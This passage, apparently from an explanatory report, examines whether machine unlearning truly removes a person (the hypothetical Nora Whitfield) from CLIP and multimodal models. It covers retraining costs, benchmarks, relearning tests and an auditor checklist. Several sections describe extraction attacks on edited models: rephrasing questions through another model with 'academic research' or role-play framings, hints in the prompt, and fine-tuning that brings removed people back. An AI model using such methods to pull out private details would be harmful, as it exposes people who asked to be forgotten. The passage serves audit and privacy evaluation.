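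These models and processors differ, so the ratios are only order-of-magnitude estimates. *Reproducible scaling laws for contrastive language-image learning* (Cherti, Beaumont and colleagues, 2022) provides figures for a closer comparison. They trained the same vision transformer designs that Hintersdorf and colleagues edited, also on LAION-400M. Each run in the table processed about 13 billion pairs.

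| Model | GPU-hours | Energy |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 8,912 | 3.12 MWh |
| ViT-B/16 | 10,736 | 3.76 MWh |
| ViT-L/14 | 46,735 | 16.36 MWh |

The speed measurements in the supplement to *Reproducible Scaling Laws* (2023) are for A100 processors, which Hintersdorf and colleagues also used. If an edit takes five minutes on one A100, training ViT-B/32 takes about 107,000 times as much computing. If the edit uses eight A100s for those five minutes, the ratio is about 13,000. The computing needed to train the same design also varies. Cherti and colleagues trained another ViT-B/32 on the same number of pairs in only 4,954 GPU-hours, using a different dataset and batch size.

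Unlike a successful edit, replacing the model also requires changes to the systems that use it. A company with an image search engine would have to recompute every stored embedding with the new encoder, and a chat service built like LLaVA would need at least a new connecting network.

### Finding every picture and mention

Retraining removes only the records that the company finds. Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025), in *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, show how hard these records can be to find. They examined 12.8 million random pairs from DataComp CommonPool, the web collection that also supplied SALMUBench's real images.

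A search for Nora's name in the captions would miss pictures that contain her name only as visible text, such as a screenshot of a staff page. An automatic detector flagged names in 1.3 million captions and in the visible text of 3.3 million images, although many of these were false alarms. Names also appeared in image metadata, such as the camera-owner field.

Searching by face can also miss images. Hong and colleagues estimate that the detector used to blur faces in the full collection of 12.8 billion pairs missed at least 100 million images with human faces. Most of those faces were small, but some were clear enough to identify a person.

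False matches are another problem. Two detectors found faces in 19% and 25% of a sample of images. At those rates, a dataset of 400 million pairs would contain roughly 76 to 100 million images with faces. If a face-recognition program wrongly accepted one in a million of these images, it would return 76 to 100 photos of strangers along with Nora's twelve, and somebody would have to check them. The company would also have to analyse the faces of everyone else in the dataset.

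Duplicates make removing a person more work, because deleting a photo from the newspaper's website, or its link from the dataset, may leave the same photo in the training data under another address. *VL-Dedup* (2026) cites an estimate that about 700 million images in LAION-2B are duplicates. Of 168 résumés that Hong and colleagues matched to real people, 20 had copies on several image-hosting sites.

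Nora could try to find the records herself, but she would first have to know that the dataset exists and includes her. When one person found their medical records in LAION-5B, a dataset developer replied that the website hosting the images was responsible.

The backdoor method avoids the search for her records at first, but the company still has to find them if it wants to keep them out of later models.

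### Repeating the run

A company that stored only links to the images may be unable to repeat its original training. CommonPool is published as a list of links and captions, and all the images were available in March 2023. By April 2025, 21.4% of the links that Hong and colleagues tried no longer worked. A model retrained on what remained would lack about a fifth of the original images, so Nora's removal would not be the only reason it differed from the old model. A company that keeps copies of the images avoids this problem, but it then has to delete her photos from those copies too.

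Later removal requests require further retraining, but handling them in batches makes this affordable for a model of SALMUBench's size. Retraining such a model every week would take about 433,000 GPU-hours a year, compared with 33,280 if it were retrained every three months. If each quarterly run handled 500 requests, retraining would take about 17 GPU-hours per person, or $50 at the assumed price.

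Because edits can be repeated within minutes, the company can store the unedited model securely and edit it afresh each time with the full list of names or faces, which prevents damage from building up over successive edits. It could use an edit to respond to Nora quickly and leave her records out of the next full training run.

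## Testing whether the person can still be reached by other questions

Hintersdorf and colleagues tested their backdoor with only one attack, identity inference, which checks whether any of a person's data were used in training. They argued that an edit that defeats this attack also protects people against narrower ones, such as membership inference, which checks whether one particular photo was used, because the model has unlearned everything connected with that photo.

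The argument's first premise is true by definition, since if one of Nora Whitfield's photos was in the training data, then some of her data were. The second premise is unsupported. A failed identity inference attack doesn't mean that nobody can learn from the model whether it was trained on her data, because the attack checks only whether her photo matches her name better than other names. Somebody who showed by another method that one of her twelve photos was in the training data would have answered the broader question too.

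Such methods can still work after the text encoder is edited. Attacks that use only image embeddings work exactly as well as before, and attacks that use captions might also work. Suppose the newspaper's caption was "Nora Whitfield opens the Harbour Street clinic". The edited encoder treats this as "human opens the Harbour Street clinic", but if CLIP had memorised the pair, the photo could still match the caption suspiciously well.

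Hintersdorf and colleagues relied on one attack because researchers had designed the existing privacy attacks for classifiers, and adapting them to CLIP is difficult. This difficulty is not evidence of whether untested attacks would succeed.

### Four kinds of question

Generative models make the problem easier to study, because a tester can ask them about a person in many ways. Sun and colleagues built IDUnlearn-Bench for this purpose, using 60 fictitious people. Each person has 25 written details and about 24 images, including face photos, fingerprints, documents and pictures that connect the person with somebody else.

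Sun and colleagues taught these people to six models with 10,050 direct questions and answers, such as "What is Anna Schmidt's ID number?" They then tested the models with 4,860 other questions, 81 per person:

- 42 ask for a fact when given the person's name, face or fingerprint.
- 22 ask who the person is when given a fact or a document, sometimes with the name masked.
- 8 ask whether two items, such as two photos or a face and a document, belong to the same person.
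- 9 ask the model to combine clues, for example to identify a relative or friend from a relationship and a further detail. Sun and colleagues call this reconstruction.

The study used seven methods to remove either one or five people. It used three versions of MMUnlearner, which changes only the weights that matter most for the removed people. The versions edit the language model, the image encoder or both.

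Most of the methods changed the model's answers too little to test whether knowledge of the people was merely hidden. After gradient ascent, gradient difference, KL minimisation, NPO or MANU, Qwen3-VL-4B still correctly answered 80% to 99% of the direct questions about the five people meant to be removed. R2MU, which was designed for text-only reasoning models, made the model forget everyone. The useful evidence therefore comes mainly from MMUnlearner.

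When MMUnlearner edited the language model of Qwen3-VL-4B, correct answers to direct questions about the removed people fell from 98.57% to 44.76%. The model still answered 93.68% of direct questions about other people. But its reconstruction score for the removed people rose slightly, from 71.11% (32 of 45 questions) to 75.56% (34 of 45).

One possible reason is that a relationship involves two people. If Anna Schmidt asks for removal and her friend Maria Rodriguez doesn't, the facts the model should keep about Maria may include her friendship with Anna. Similarly, a colleague's staff profile could lead a model back to Nora.

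### Comparing the scores with an untaught model

A reconstruction score of 75.56% is hard to interpret without knowing how many questions a model that never learned about these people can answer. Sun and colleagues also measured this. The table shows their results, in percent, for MMUnlearner's language-model version after it removed five people.

| Model and question | Removed people: untaught | Taught | After removal | Other people: taught | After removal |
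|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, facts from identity | 10.48 | 98.57 | 44.76 | 100.00 | 93.68 |
| 4B, identity from facts | 20.91 | 70.00 | 49.09 | 72.81 | 69.50 |
| 4B, linking | 0.00 | 100.00 | 100.00 | 82.05 | 81.59 |
| 4B, reconstruction | 24.44 | 71.11 | 75.56 | 71.92 | 66.26 |
| 8B, facts from identity | 8.10 | 98.57 | 14.29 | 100.00 | 64.03 |
| 8B, identity from facts | 13.64 | 70.00 | 20.00 | 73.14 | 58.76 |
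| 8B, linking | 0.00 | 65.00 | 77.50 | 52.27 | 30.23 |
| 8B, reconstruction | 28.89 | 71.11 | 33.33 | 73.94 | 69.90 |

An untaught model can presumably read some names from the documents and guess other answers from the question. The 4B result of 75.56% is about three times the untaught model's score, so a model can lose much of its direct recall and still answer questions that combine clues.

The 8B result is different because the edited model got only two more of the 45 reconstruction questions right than the untaught model did (33.33% compared with 28.89%). Sun and colleagues count it as another case in which reconstruction survives, since the edited model scored only 14.29% on direct questions. About 11% of the improvement from teaching remained for reconstruction, compared with 7% for direct questions. The main fault of this edit is its collateral forgetting, because the model could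 no longer answer more than a third of the direct questions about people it should have kept.

On LLaVA-1.5-7B, the same edit lowered the reconstruction score to 13.33%, far below the untaught model's 62.22%. As in SALMUBench, a gap this large suggests that the edit damaged the model rather than making it forget more thoroughly.

The untaught reconstruction scores for Qwen3-VL-2B are inconsistent. They correspond to 307 correct answers out of 540 (56.9%) in the experiment that removed one person and 145 (26.9%) in the experiment that removed five, although both used the same model and the same full set of questions. MMUnlearner's three versions scored between 46.67% and 55.56% after removing five people. These scores are well above the untaught level if the lower count is right, but below it if the higher one is.

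### Asking in both directions

A model that can't name Nora's workplace when asked about her may still name Nora when asked who works there. To test this, Sun and colleagues selected person-fact pairs that the taught models could retrieve in both directions. After MMUnlearner edited the language model, the models retrieved the following shares of these pairs.

| Model | From person to fact | From fact to person |
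|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 16.67% | 66.67% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 40.00% | 100.00% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 4.00% | 60.00% |

The edit had mostly suppressed answers to questions asked in the usual direction, but questions asked in the other direction still worked. The pattern was reversed on LLaVA-1.5-7B, which couldn't name the person in any of the selected pairs but still supplied the fact in 20% of them. A tester therefore can't know in advance which direction will reveal more.

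Whether a fact can be recovered also depends on how the question identifies the person. On Qwen3-VL-4B, the most successful of three routes (name, face or fingerprint) recovered 53.62% of the facts the model had known, while trying all three recovered 66.67%. Masking the names on documents made almost no difference to the edit's success. The model still identified the person in 70.37% of the cases it had previously got right, compared with 70.00% when the document or question contained an explicit identifier.

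*Does Forgetting Transfer Across Modalities?* (2026) introduces a benchmark for a similar gap with real-world knowledge. It removes a fact through text and then tests for it with an image, or the other way round. It uses different images for removal and testing, so a model can't pass simply by failing to recognise the pictures used in the edit.

Some facts make poor test questions. Across the MMUnlearner experiments, the models gave the right gender through at least one route for every removed person and the right medication for 98.67%, but the right ID number for only 30.67%. In this benchmark, 41 of the 60 people take no medication, so "None" is usually correct. The scoring also accepts any response that contains the right answer as a string of letters, so "female" passes when the right answer is "male". A test should rely on details that few people share and that nobody could guess from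 a name or photo.

### Linking questions whose answer is always yes

The linking questions are meant to show whether a model still connects two pieces of evidence about the same person. But in every pair tested, both pieces belong to the same person, so a model that always answers "yes" scores 100%. LLaVA-1.5-7B answered "yes" to all 480 questions before it had learned anything about these people. Sun and colleagues therefore exclude LLaVA's results from their conclusions about linking.

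The same caution applies to their claim that an edit can make linking easier. On Qwen3-VL-2B, MMUnlearner's language-model version raised the score for removed people from 42.50% to 92.50%, but it also raised the score for everyone else from 34.09% to 73.64%. The edit may just have made the model more likely to answer "yes".

That explanation fits the 8B model less well, because its score rose for removed people and fell for others. The edit may have left a real link intact, or it may have made the removed people's faces look alike to the model, so it would also match two different removed people. Adding pairs whose correct answer is "no" would distinguish the two.

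### Removing one person or five

Removing five people generally left more information accessible than removing one. Sun and colleagues tested both cases on five models with four kinds of question, using the language-model version of MMUnlearner. The score for removed people was higher after removing five than after removing one in 16 of the 20 comparisons, lower in two and unchanged at 100% in two. On Qwen3-VL-4B, the reconstruction score rose from 11.11% to 75.56%.

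They conclude that tests with one person underestimate what remains after a larger removal. However, the one-person edit of Qwen3-VL-4B also did more damage to answers about everyone else. The model answered 68.64% of direct questions about them correctly, compared with 93.68% after the removal of five people. Part of the difference in what remains may therefore come from a harsher edit.

On LLaVA-1.5-7B, recall about other people was nearly the same after both edits, at 95.84% and 94.46%. Direct recall about removed people was higher after five removals (42.38%) than after one (28.57%), so the number of people removed seems to matter. The size of the effect is uncertain because the single person differs from the group of five and has only nine reconstruction questions. A company that handles requests in batches should test the whole batch.

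### Questions that adapt to the answers

IDUnlearn-Bench uses fixed questions, but somebody looking for Nora's details can rephrase a question until the model reveals them. In *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026), from the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Microsoft, tested this on Llama-3.2-3B, a text-only model they had taught facts about 200 fictitious authors. Microsoft Research's *Forgotten, or just hidden?* (2026) presented the results to a wider audience in November.

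Gupta and colleagues compared six unlearning methods. Two work through the prompt without changing the weights, and these did badly on the standard tests once the number of authors to forget increased. The other four change the weights: NPO; SimNPO, a simplified version of NPO; AltPO, which also rewards plausible alternative answers; and RMU, which redirects the model's internal activations. The researchers attacked only these four, using 40 questions about two removed authors.

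1. A second language model rewrites a question in one of eight styles. It may claim that the request is for academic research, for example, or ask the model to play a role.
2. The edited model answers.
3. A third model scores the answer from 0 to 1 according to how much of the correct answer it reveals.
4. A score above 0.2 counts as a success. If the attack fails, the second model changes the question and tries again.

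The table compares the success rate with Forget Quality, a standard score that approaches 1 when the edited model behaves like a model trained without the removed authors.

| Method | Forget Quality | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | – | 87.5% |
| NPO | 0.919 | 72.8% |
| SimNPO | 0.999 | 74.7% |
| AltPO | 0.919 | 75.3% |
| RMU | 0.765 | 84.3% |

SimNPO's standard score is almost perfect, but the attack succeeded nearly as often as it did without unlearning. Simply asking the model to answer "based on your training data" succeeded in 77.5% to 82.5% of cases.

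These figures probably overstate how much information the models retained. Gupta and colleagues give no attack score for a model that was never trained on the authors in the questions, so it is unclear how many successes were guesses. In their main example, the model gives Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti's birthplace as Kuwait City, which anyone could guess from his name.

The scoring also counts some wrong answers as leaks. Asked about the same author's parents, one model answered that they were an architect and a journalist. The correct answer was a florist and a game developer, but the automated judge gave the response a score of 0.739. A person who checked ten answers agreed with the judge on seven. In the other three, the judge had counted two wrong answers as leaks and missed one real leak.

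Gupta and colleagues defend the judge by showing that its scores correlate strongly (0.924) with ROUGE-L, a measure of shared wording. But the wrong answer about the parents shares 11 of the correct answer's 14 words in the same order, because both repeat the phrasing of the question, so the correlation doesn't show that the judge's scores measure factual accuracy. Retrying makes such an error more likely. If the judge accepted one wrong answer in five, an attacker who got five independent wrong answers would have a 67% chance of having at least one accepted.

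Some of the leaks are nevertheless real. After unlearning with NPO, the model reproduced word for word a 27-word answer about how an author's parents had influenced his style, which nobody could have guessed. The study shows that a model can score well on the standard test and still reveal facts when a question is worded differently, but it doesn't establish that three quarters of the facts survived.

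Translating the questions into seven other languages produced far fewer leaks, 33 in 1,116 answers. This result is also hard to interpret, because the test again relied on wording shared with the correct answers. If those answers stayed in English, the test could have missed facts that a model revealed in Arabic or Japanese.

### How a test can mislead

A strong attack can also make a model output information it had not stored. *Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) examined attacks that optimise the numbers fed into a model instead of choosing words. These attacks could make a model output any information, so their success is not evidence that removal was incomplete.

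Ordinary questions can have a milder form of the same problem. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) found that some tests teach the model the answer again, and recommends putting as little new information as possible into a test. But a realistic test may need to include some information, because somebody searching for Nora may already know a few things about her. *What Should Remain After Forgetting?* (2026) simulated such a user by giving models two true answers about a removed author before asking for a third. Testers can use such hints if the hints don't make the answer easier to infer, which they can check by giving equivalent hints about an invented person.

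A low score can also mislead. 王 (2026), in *删了聊天记录，大模型就真的忘了吗？*, a Chinese news report, describes a broken model that repeated the same word whether asked about a person's home city or the hair colour visible in a photo. It would have scored well on forgetting because it revealed no private facts.

A model may also fail to state an answer that it still ranks first. An Anthropic study examined 23 text models that had been trained to forget knowledge about hacking (described in 新智元's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活*, 2026). When the researchers compared the probabilities of the possible answers instead of asking for a letter from A to D, 14 of the models still ranked the right answer first on most of the questions whose answers they had known before. *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods* (2025) also examines both written answers and the probabilities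 behind them. An auditor with access to a model's probabilities can check in the same way whether it still ranks Nora's workplace first.

Tests that use photos should measure how much the photo contributes to the answer. *Reasoning-Aware Cross-Modal Association Unlearning in Multimodal Large Reasoning Models* (2026) does this by replacing the photo with a blank image or a photo of someone else. Before unlearning, the leakage score was 50.28% with the right photo, 22.52% with the wrong one and 15.52% with a blank image, so some of the apparent recognition came from the question alone. The paper's method reduced leakage by 42.89 points with the right photo but by less than four points in the other two cases, which suggests that it mainly affected the link between the face and what the model knows about the person.

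### Identity in the image embeddings

CLIP's image embeddings can link two photos of the same person without using a name. In *From Measurement to Mitigation*, George, Yeh and colleagues (2026), who work at the identity-verification company Persona, measured how well this works. They trained a simple program on the embeddings of some people, then used it to decide whether pairs of photos of other people showed the same person. They aimed for a threshold that wrongly accepts one in 10,000 pairs of strangers.

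The table shows the percentage of true pairs that the program accepted when it had 16 training photos per person. DINOv2 is a general image encoder trained without captions, and ArcFace is a dedicated face-recognition encoder.

| Encoder | CelebA | VGGFace2 |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 5.7 | 1.6 |
| CLIP | 19.8 | 14.1 |
| CLIP after removing identity directions | 13.0 | 2.3 |
| ArcFace | 94.0 | 79.6 |

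CLIP is much worse than ArcFace at matching photos of the same person, but it accepts far more true pairs than the 0.01% expected by chance. How much that matters depends on the number of photos searched. In a search of ten million photos of other people, about 1,000 would pass the threshold, so finding Nora's pictures would take further work. A match would usually be right if the search covered only photos of a clinic's 50 employees.

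Editing the text encoder changes none of these figures. *Semantic Leakage from Image Embeddings* (2026) reports that stored embeddings can reveal what a picture shows even if nobody reconstructs the picture, and its tests include CLIP. A company that removes Nora should therefore also delete the embeddings of her photos from its search index.

George and colleagues tried to remove identity from the embeddings without retraining the encoder. They averaged the embeddings of each person's photos and found the directions in which these averages differed most. They then subtracted the part of every embedding that lay along those directions, the same calculation that *Erasing CLIP Memories* applies to the direction of a name. They removed 192 directions from CLIP's 512-entry embeddings and rescaled the result to length 1. In a test that classified ImageNet pictures by their nearest neighbours,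 CLIP kept 98.3% of its original accuracy.

They describe the remaining matches as typically close to chance, but on CelebA the program still accepted 13.0% of CLIP's true pairs. The CelebA test had only about 6,400 pairs of different people, too few to measure an error rate of one in 10,000. The method seems to reduce identity information, especially on VGGFace2, but it does so for everyone. It acts on the finished embedding, so anyone with the encoder can skip it, and it wouldn't affect LLaVA.

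### A test list for an auditor

An auditor needs the models from before and after the edit, photos not used in the edit, and a control group of people the model should still recognise. There is usually no version of a large pretrained model that was trained without the person, so the auditor can estimate how often guessing succeeds by asking the same questions about invented people with similar names and jobs. The following tests leave the weights unchanged, so they can miss knowledge that further training would reveal.

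1. Put every question to the unedited model first. If it never knew Nora's workplace, the edited model's failure to give it shows nothing.
2. Ask for facts using her name, her face, and both together. Reword each question, and repeat the photo questions with a blank image and with somebody else's photo.
3. Ask for her name using her workplace, her job and documents with the name covered. Include nicknames, initials and misspellings.
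4. Ask about her through colleagues, relatives and group photos.
5. Show pairs of photos and ask whether they show the same person. Make "no" the correct answer for half of them, and include pairs of two different removed people.
6. Let another model rewrite failed questions, with the same number of attempts for Nora, the control group and the invented people. Have a person check the answers that count as leaks.
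7. Compare the probability of each correct answer with those of equally plausible wrong ones, if the company gives access to them.
8. For CLIP, run the identity inference attack with the edited encoders and again with the original text encoder. Then match her photos with each other and with photos of strangers, using single and averaged embeddings.
9. Record refusals, wrong answers and nonsense separately. Ask about visible details in her photos to check that the model can still interpret them.
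10. Report the results for each person as numbers of questions, and count a fact as accessible if any route reveals it. Apply the same rule to the invented people. If none of 45 independent questions succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as about 6%.

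## Testing whether further training brings the person back

A relearning test trains the edited model a little further and checks whether the removed knowledge returns. If it returns much faster than a model could learn it from scratch, the edit probably hid the knowledge instead of erasing it.

### What a relearning test can show

The simplest version of this test trains the model on photos of Nora Whitfield captioned with her name, then asks it who she is. A correct answer is little evidence that the model had retained her identity, because any working model can learn to match a name to a face from examples, even if her photos were not in its original training data. The test also differs from most real threats, since somebody who can caption her photos already knows her name.

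A better version of the test trains the edited model on only some of the removed people and asks it about the rest. If a company removed 20 people in one run, for example, the tester could train the model on four of them and ask about the other 16. The new training data contain nothing about those 16, so if the model starts giving their names or jobs again, the information was probably still in the weights.

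Part of the gain could also come from better guessing, because the training may teach the model which kinds of answers are common. Giving the same training to a retrained reference model, which has never learned about any of the 20 people, controls for this. These invented figures show how to compare the two models.

| Model | Correct about the 16, before | Correct after training on the other four |
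|---|---|---|
| Edited model | 10% | 55% |
| Retrained reference | 8% | 14% |

The reference gains 6 points and the edited model gains 45, so about 39 points come from knowledge the edit did not remove. If the reference had also reached 55%, the result would not be evidence that any knowledge remained.

Without a retrained reference, the tester can estimate the guessing by asking the newly trained model about invented people as well.

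If Nora is the only person the company removed, the tester can hold back facts instead of people, for example by training on her job and asking for her date of birth. This doesn't work for the link between her face and her name, because any training photo captioned with her name teaches that link again.

### Retraining on photos of the removed people

Lin and colleagues tested 13 removal methods on real people, using Qwen2.5-VL-3B and photos from VGGFace2. They chose ten celebrities whom the model could already name, removed three and kept seven. They then trained each edited model on between 1% and 100% of the removed people's photos, using the unedited model's answers as the correct ones. They had 500 photos of each person and set aside a fifth for testing, so 1% was about 12 photos, or four per removed person.

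The table shows the percentage of photos for which the model gave the right name. RAZOR and HFRU edit only the image encoder. RAZOR changes selected parts of it, while HFRU trains it first on wrong labels, then with rewards for describing a removed person without naming anyone.

| Method | Other people, after removal | Removed people, after removal | After 1% of photos | After 10% | After 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
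| Unedited model | 81.1 | 77.3 | – | – | – |
| SLUG | 21.3 | 4.3 | 87.0 | 96.7 | 97.0 |
| RAZOR | 40.3 | 6.0 | 78.3 | 90.0 | 95.0 |
| HFRU | 99.1 | 0.3 | 15.7 | 8.0 | 96.7 |
| MMUnlearner | 86.9 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 45.3 |
| NPO | 4.7 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Training on about 12 photos was enough to bring back the three people SLUG had removed. The same training raised correct naming of the other seven people from 21.3% to 82.0%, although it included no photos of them. SLUG's edit therefore seems to have disrupted the model's general ability to name people, which a little training repaired.

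Lin and colleagues had no retrained model to compare against, but comparing the two methods partly makes up for this. The model edited with MMUnlearner still named most other people, yet learned almost nothing from the same 12 photos. So 12 photos are probably too few to teach a model three faces from nothing, which would mean most of SLUG's recovery came from knowledge it had left in the weights. The comparison isn't conclusive, because MMUnlearner's edit may also have made those faces harder to learn.

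NPO's low figures don't show that it resists further training, since that model could hardly name anyone. MMUnlearner gave the best evidence of resistance to further training. The paper puts MMUnlearner's turning point at training on half of the removed photos, but the detailed results show that training on a quarter of them already restored 45.3% of the names.

Training on larger shares of the removed people's photos clearly taught the names again. After training on all the photos, the HFRU model named these people correctly 98.0% of the time, compared with 77.3% before any removal. Its accuracy on the other seven fell to 6.6%.

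HFRU looked less resistant to further training when the question included the name, as in "Is the person in the image Alex Ferguson?" After removal, the model said yes for 4% of the removed people's photos, and after training on 1% of the photos, it said yes for 61%. But yes was always the right answer, and the model also said yes for every photo of the other seven people, so it may only have become more likely to agree.

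### Unrelated pictures and hints

Lin and colleagues also trained the edited models on up to 1,000 images from PACS, a collection of photos, paintings, cartoons and sketches that included none of the ten celebrities. They concluded that unrelated images don't restore the removed knowledge and mainly harm recognition of other people. That fits the results after 1,000 images, but several models partly recovered after the first 200.

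The clearest case is UNDIAL, which trains a model to reproduce its own earlier output with the removed answers made less likely. After removal, the model named the person in 0.3% of photos of removed people and 2.7% of photos of other people. After further training on 200 unrelated images, these figures rose to 27.3% and 97.1%. By 1,000 images they had fallen to 0.3% and 25.3%, so a tester who checked only the final model would have missed the recovery.

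This is strong evidence that some knowledge had survived, because the images could not have taught the model what the removed people looked like. It also means a removed person can return without anybody trying to bring them back, so a company that fine-tunes an edited model for some other purpose should repeat its removal tests afterwards. HFRU and MMUnlearner did better. After further training on 200 images, models edited with either method still named the person in only 0.3% of photos of removed people, but in about 99% of photos of other people.

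Hints in the prompt had a similar effect without changing any weights. For Alex Ferguson, the hint described a veteran football coach known for leading competitive teams. With such hints, the model edited by SLUG named the person in 32.7% of the removed people's photos, up from 4.3%. The unedited model also improved, from 77.3% to 89.7%, so part of the rise may come from the hint itself. Hints made no difference to the models edited by HFRU or MMUnlearner.

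### Holding people back

Ko and colleagues used the stronger design to test PAVA, their method that edits selected layers of the language model. They removed 25 fictitious people from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, retrained the edited model on 10%, 20% or 30% of them, then asked it about the rest. The unedited model had answered 84% of the questions about the 25 people correctly.

The table shows the gain in percentage points on the people held back. The last column divides the gain at 30% by the accuracy each method had removed. This ratio is a rough estimate because it assumes the people held back started at the average for the whole group.

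| Method | Correct after removal | Gain at 10% | Gain at 20% | Gain at 30% | Share of loss regained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 40% | 8.0 | 20.8 | 30.4 | 69% |
| NPO | 60% | 4.3 | 10.0 | 11.8 | 49% |
| Gradient difference | 54% | 2.9 | 3.3 | 7.8 | 26% |
| KL minimisation | 72% | −1.0 | 5.0 | 7.8 | 65% |
| PAVA | 36% | 2.2 | 1.7 | 2.9 | 6% |

KL minimisation and gradient difference gained the same number of points at 30%, but KL minimisation had removed much less. PAVA had removed the most and regained the least, which is good evidence that its edit resists this kind of training.

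Ko and colleagues suggest that the model trained with gradient ascent recovered so much because gradient ascent had damaged its ability to answer. But 98% of its answers about the removed people were still of the right type, such as a place for a question about where somebody lives. Its accuracy on other people had fallen from 83.4% to 61.2%, so the further training may instead have repaired a general loss of facts about people.

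The test has no retrained model for comparison, so some of the gains may come from better guessing. The test is also small. Judging by the scores, it appears to have about two questions per person, so each question is worth 2.5 points when 20 people are held back. Ko and colleagues state that the test does not certify removal.

Wang and colleagues tested their visual knowledge distillation, which edits only the vision side of the model, by training the edited model further on 20% of the removed visual data for five rounds. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions with photos rose only from 29.3% to 30.6%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. In the same test, accuracy rose from 29.1% to 37.4% for MMUnlearner and from 38.6% to 42.9% for MANU. The unedited LLaVA model had scored 45.8%, so further training restored about half of the accuracy that MMUnlearner had removed.

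The 1.3-point rise is more reassuring if the test covered only people held out of the retraining, because it would then mean that little of the knowledge came back. If the test also covered the people in the retraining data, restoring knowledge of that fifth alone should have added about 3.3 points, so a rise of 1.3 would suggest that the training was too weak to teach even the people it included.

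### What a retrained reference does

*Unlearning's Blind Spots* includes the control that these tests lack, but it uses image classifiers, which have no language model. A classifier turns a photo into features, and its final layer compares them with one set of weights per category. The test changes only the removed category's weights, rebuilding them in three steps.

1. Take five photos of the removed category and average their features: p = (1/5) · Σ φ(x_i), where φ(x_i) stands for the features of photo i.
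2. Scale p to length 1 and blend it with the category's edited weights: w = α · p/‖p‖ + (1 − α) · w_edited. At α = 1, the average replaces the edited weights completely.
3. Choose α so that accuracy on the other categories falls by no more than one percentage point.

The table shows accuracy on the removed categories before and after this test. The researchers removed one category from CIFAR-10 and 500 people from CASIA-WebFace, a collection of face photos. Spotter, the paper's own method, pushes the features of removed photos apart.

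| Model | CIFAR-10, before | After | Faces, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained reference | 0.0% | 58.7% | 0.0% | 78.9% |
| SalUn | 0.0% | 95.3% | – | – |
| DELETE | 0.0% | 83.8% | 1.3% | 25.5% |
| Spotter | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.7% | 7.1% |

DELETE's recovery on faces (25.5%) is no evidence that knowledge of these people survived. The reference reached 78.9% without ever having trained on them, because a good face encoder can also tell strangers apart.

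On CIFAR-10, models edited with SalUn and DELETE recovered more accuracy than the reference model, so the edits probably left some information about the removed category in the models. A gentler version of the test separates the models better. At α = 0.6, accuracy rose to 2.2% for the reference model, 29.3% for DELETE and 76.2% for SalUn. Testers should therefore use several strengths, because a very strong test can make even a model that never learned a category recognize it.

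Spotter recovered far less than the reference because it is designed to stop anyone from quickly making the model recognise a removed person again. The paper explicitly rejects the retrained model as its standard. Spotter would protect Nora more than retraining would, but a model that is unusually bad at learning her face might also reveal that she had asked for removal.

The same paper shows why a failed relearning test is weak evidence of erasure. Briefly fine-tuning the edited classifiers on a few images from the removed category mostly failed to restore it, but averaging the features of a few such images restored it in several of the same models.

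### Text models that recovered from near zero

The largest changes occurred in text-only models. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026) removed scientific abstracts and program code from Yi-6B, a language model with six billion weights, in 100 successive rounds. They then trained it again on all the removed texts. The learning rates in the table are the ones used for the removal.

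| Removal method | Learning rate | Removed texts: original | After removal | After retraining | Other texts: original | After removal | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random labels | 0.000005 | 78.9% | 0.1% | 80.8% | 65.5% | 0.4% | 65.3% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.000005 | 78.9% | 9.1% | 80.0% | 65.5% | 6.2% | 65.0% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.00003 | 78.9% | 0.0% | 2.1% | 65.5% | 0.0% | 1.8% |

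The recovery on removed texts could be new learning, since the model was trained on them again. But accuracy also returned almost to its original level on the other texts, which were not in the retraining data, and new learning can't easily explain that. At the lower learning rate, removal had mainly stopped the model from using what it had learned, while at the higher rate it had permanently broken the model.

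Accuracy after removal was near zero for both random labels at the lower rate and gradient ascent at the higher one, so it could not be used to predict which model would recover. Small changes near a model's output can greatly alter its answers while leaving most of its internal activity intact. Xu and colleagues therefore measured how far the activity in each layer had moved from the original. For gradient ascent, the average distance before retraining was 11.5 at the lower rate and 133 at the higher one. An auditor who has both versions of a model could use this measure as an early warning, but a large distance may simply mean the edit has wrecked the model.

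Further training restored collapsed models that had not recovered with reworded prompts, jailbreaks, lower numerical precision or five examples in the prompt. A model can therefore pass every test based on questions and still recover after a little training.

Xu and colleagues also tested a method that changes only the most influential weights. It reduced accuracy on the removed texts to 27.8%, and retraining on unrelated data raised it only to 31.5%. This is weak evidence of lasting, selective removal, because accuracy on other texts also fell by 14 points and retraining on unrelated data is a mild test. In their main experiments, retraining on a tenth of the removed texts was enough to restore performance.

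### Why the same method gives different results

In a test by Ko and colleagues, further training restored more than two thirds of what a model had lost through gradient ascent. Before that training, the model could still answer most questions about other people. In a test by Lin and colleagues, a model edited with the same method regained nothing after training on 10% of the removed photos. The edit had left it unable to name anyone, so it had to recover that general ability before the test could detect any remaining knowledge of the removed people.

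Recovery also depends on the retraining data. Xu and colleagues found that retraining on the removed texts restored performance fastest, while other texts from the same sources and unrelated texts worked more slowly. In one study, a model edited with MMUnlearner showed no recovery after retraining on 10% of the photos, but in another, which used a different model and fictitious people, it recovered half of what it had lost after retraining on 20% of the data. A published result for a method therefore can't replace testing the company's own edited model.

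### Whether training would undo the backdoor

None of the five relearning studies includes a CLIP model edited with the backdoor method. Methods for cleaning malicious backdoors out of models often rely on further training with clean data, but the relearning studies don't show whether such cleaning would also undo a privacy edit. The following is therefore reasoning rather than a measured result.

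A little further training can probably reverse the text encoder edit, because weight regularisation keeps the edited weights close to the originals. When a company redirects 64 names to the same neutral target in one run, the redirections may rely largely on the same weight changes, so restoring a few names could weaken the redirection of the rest.

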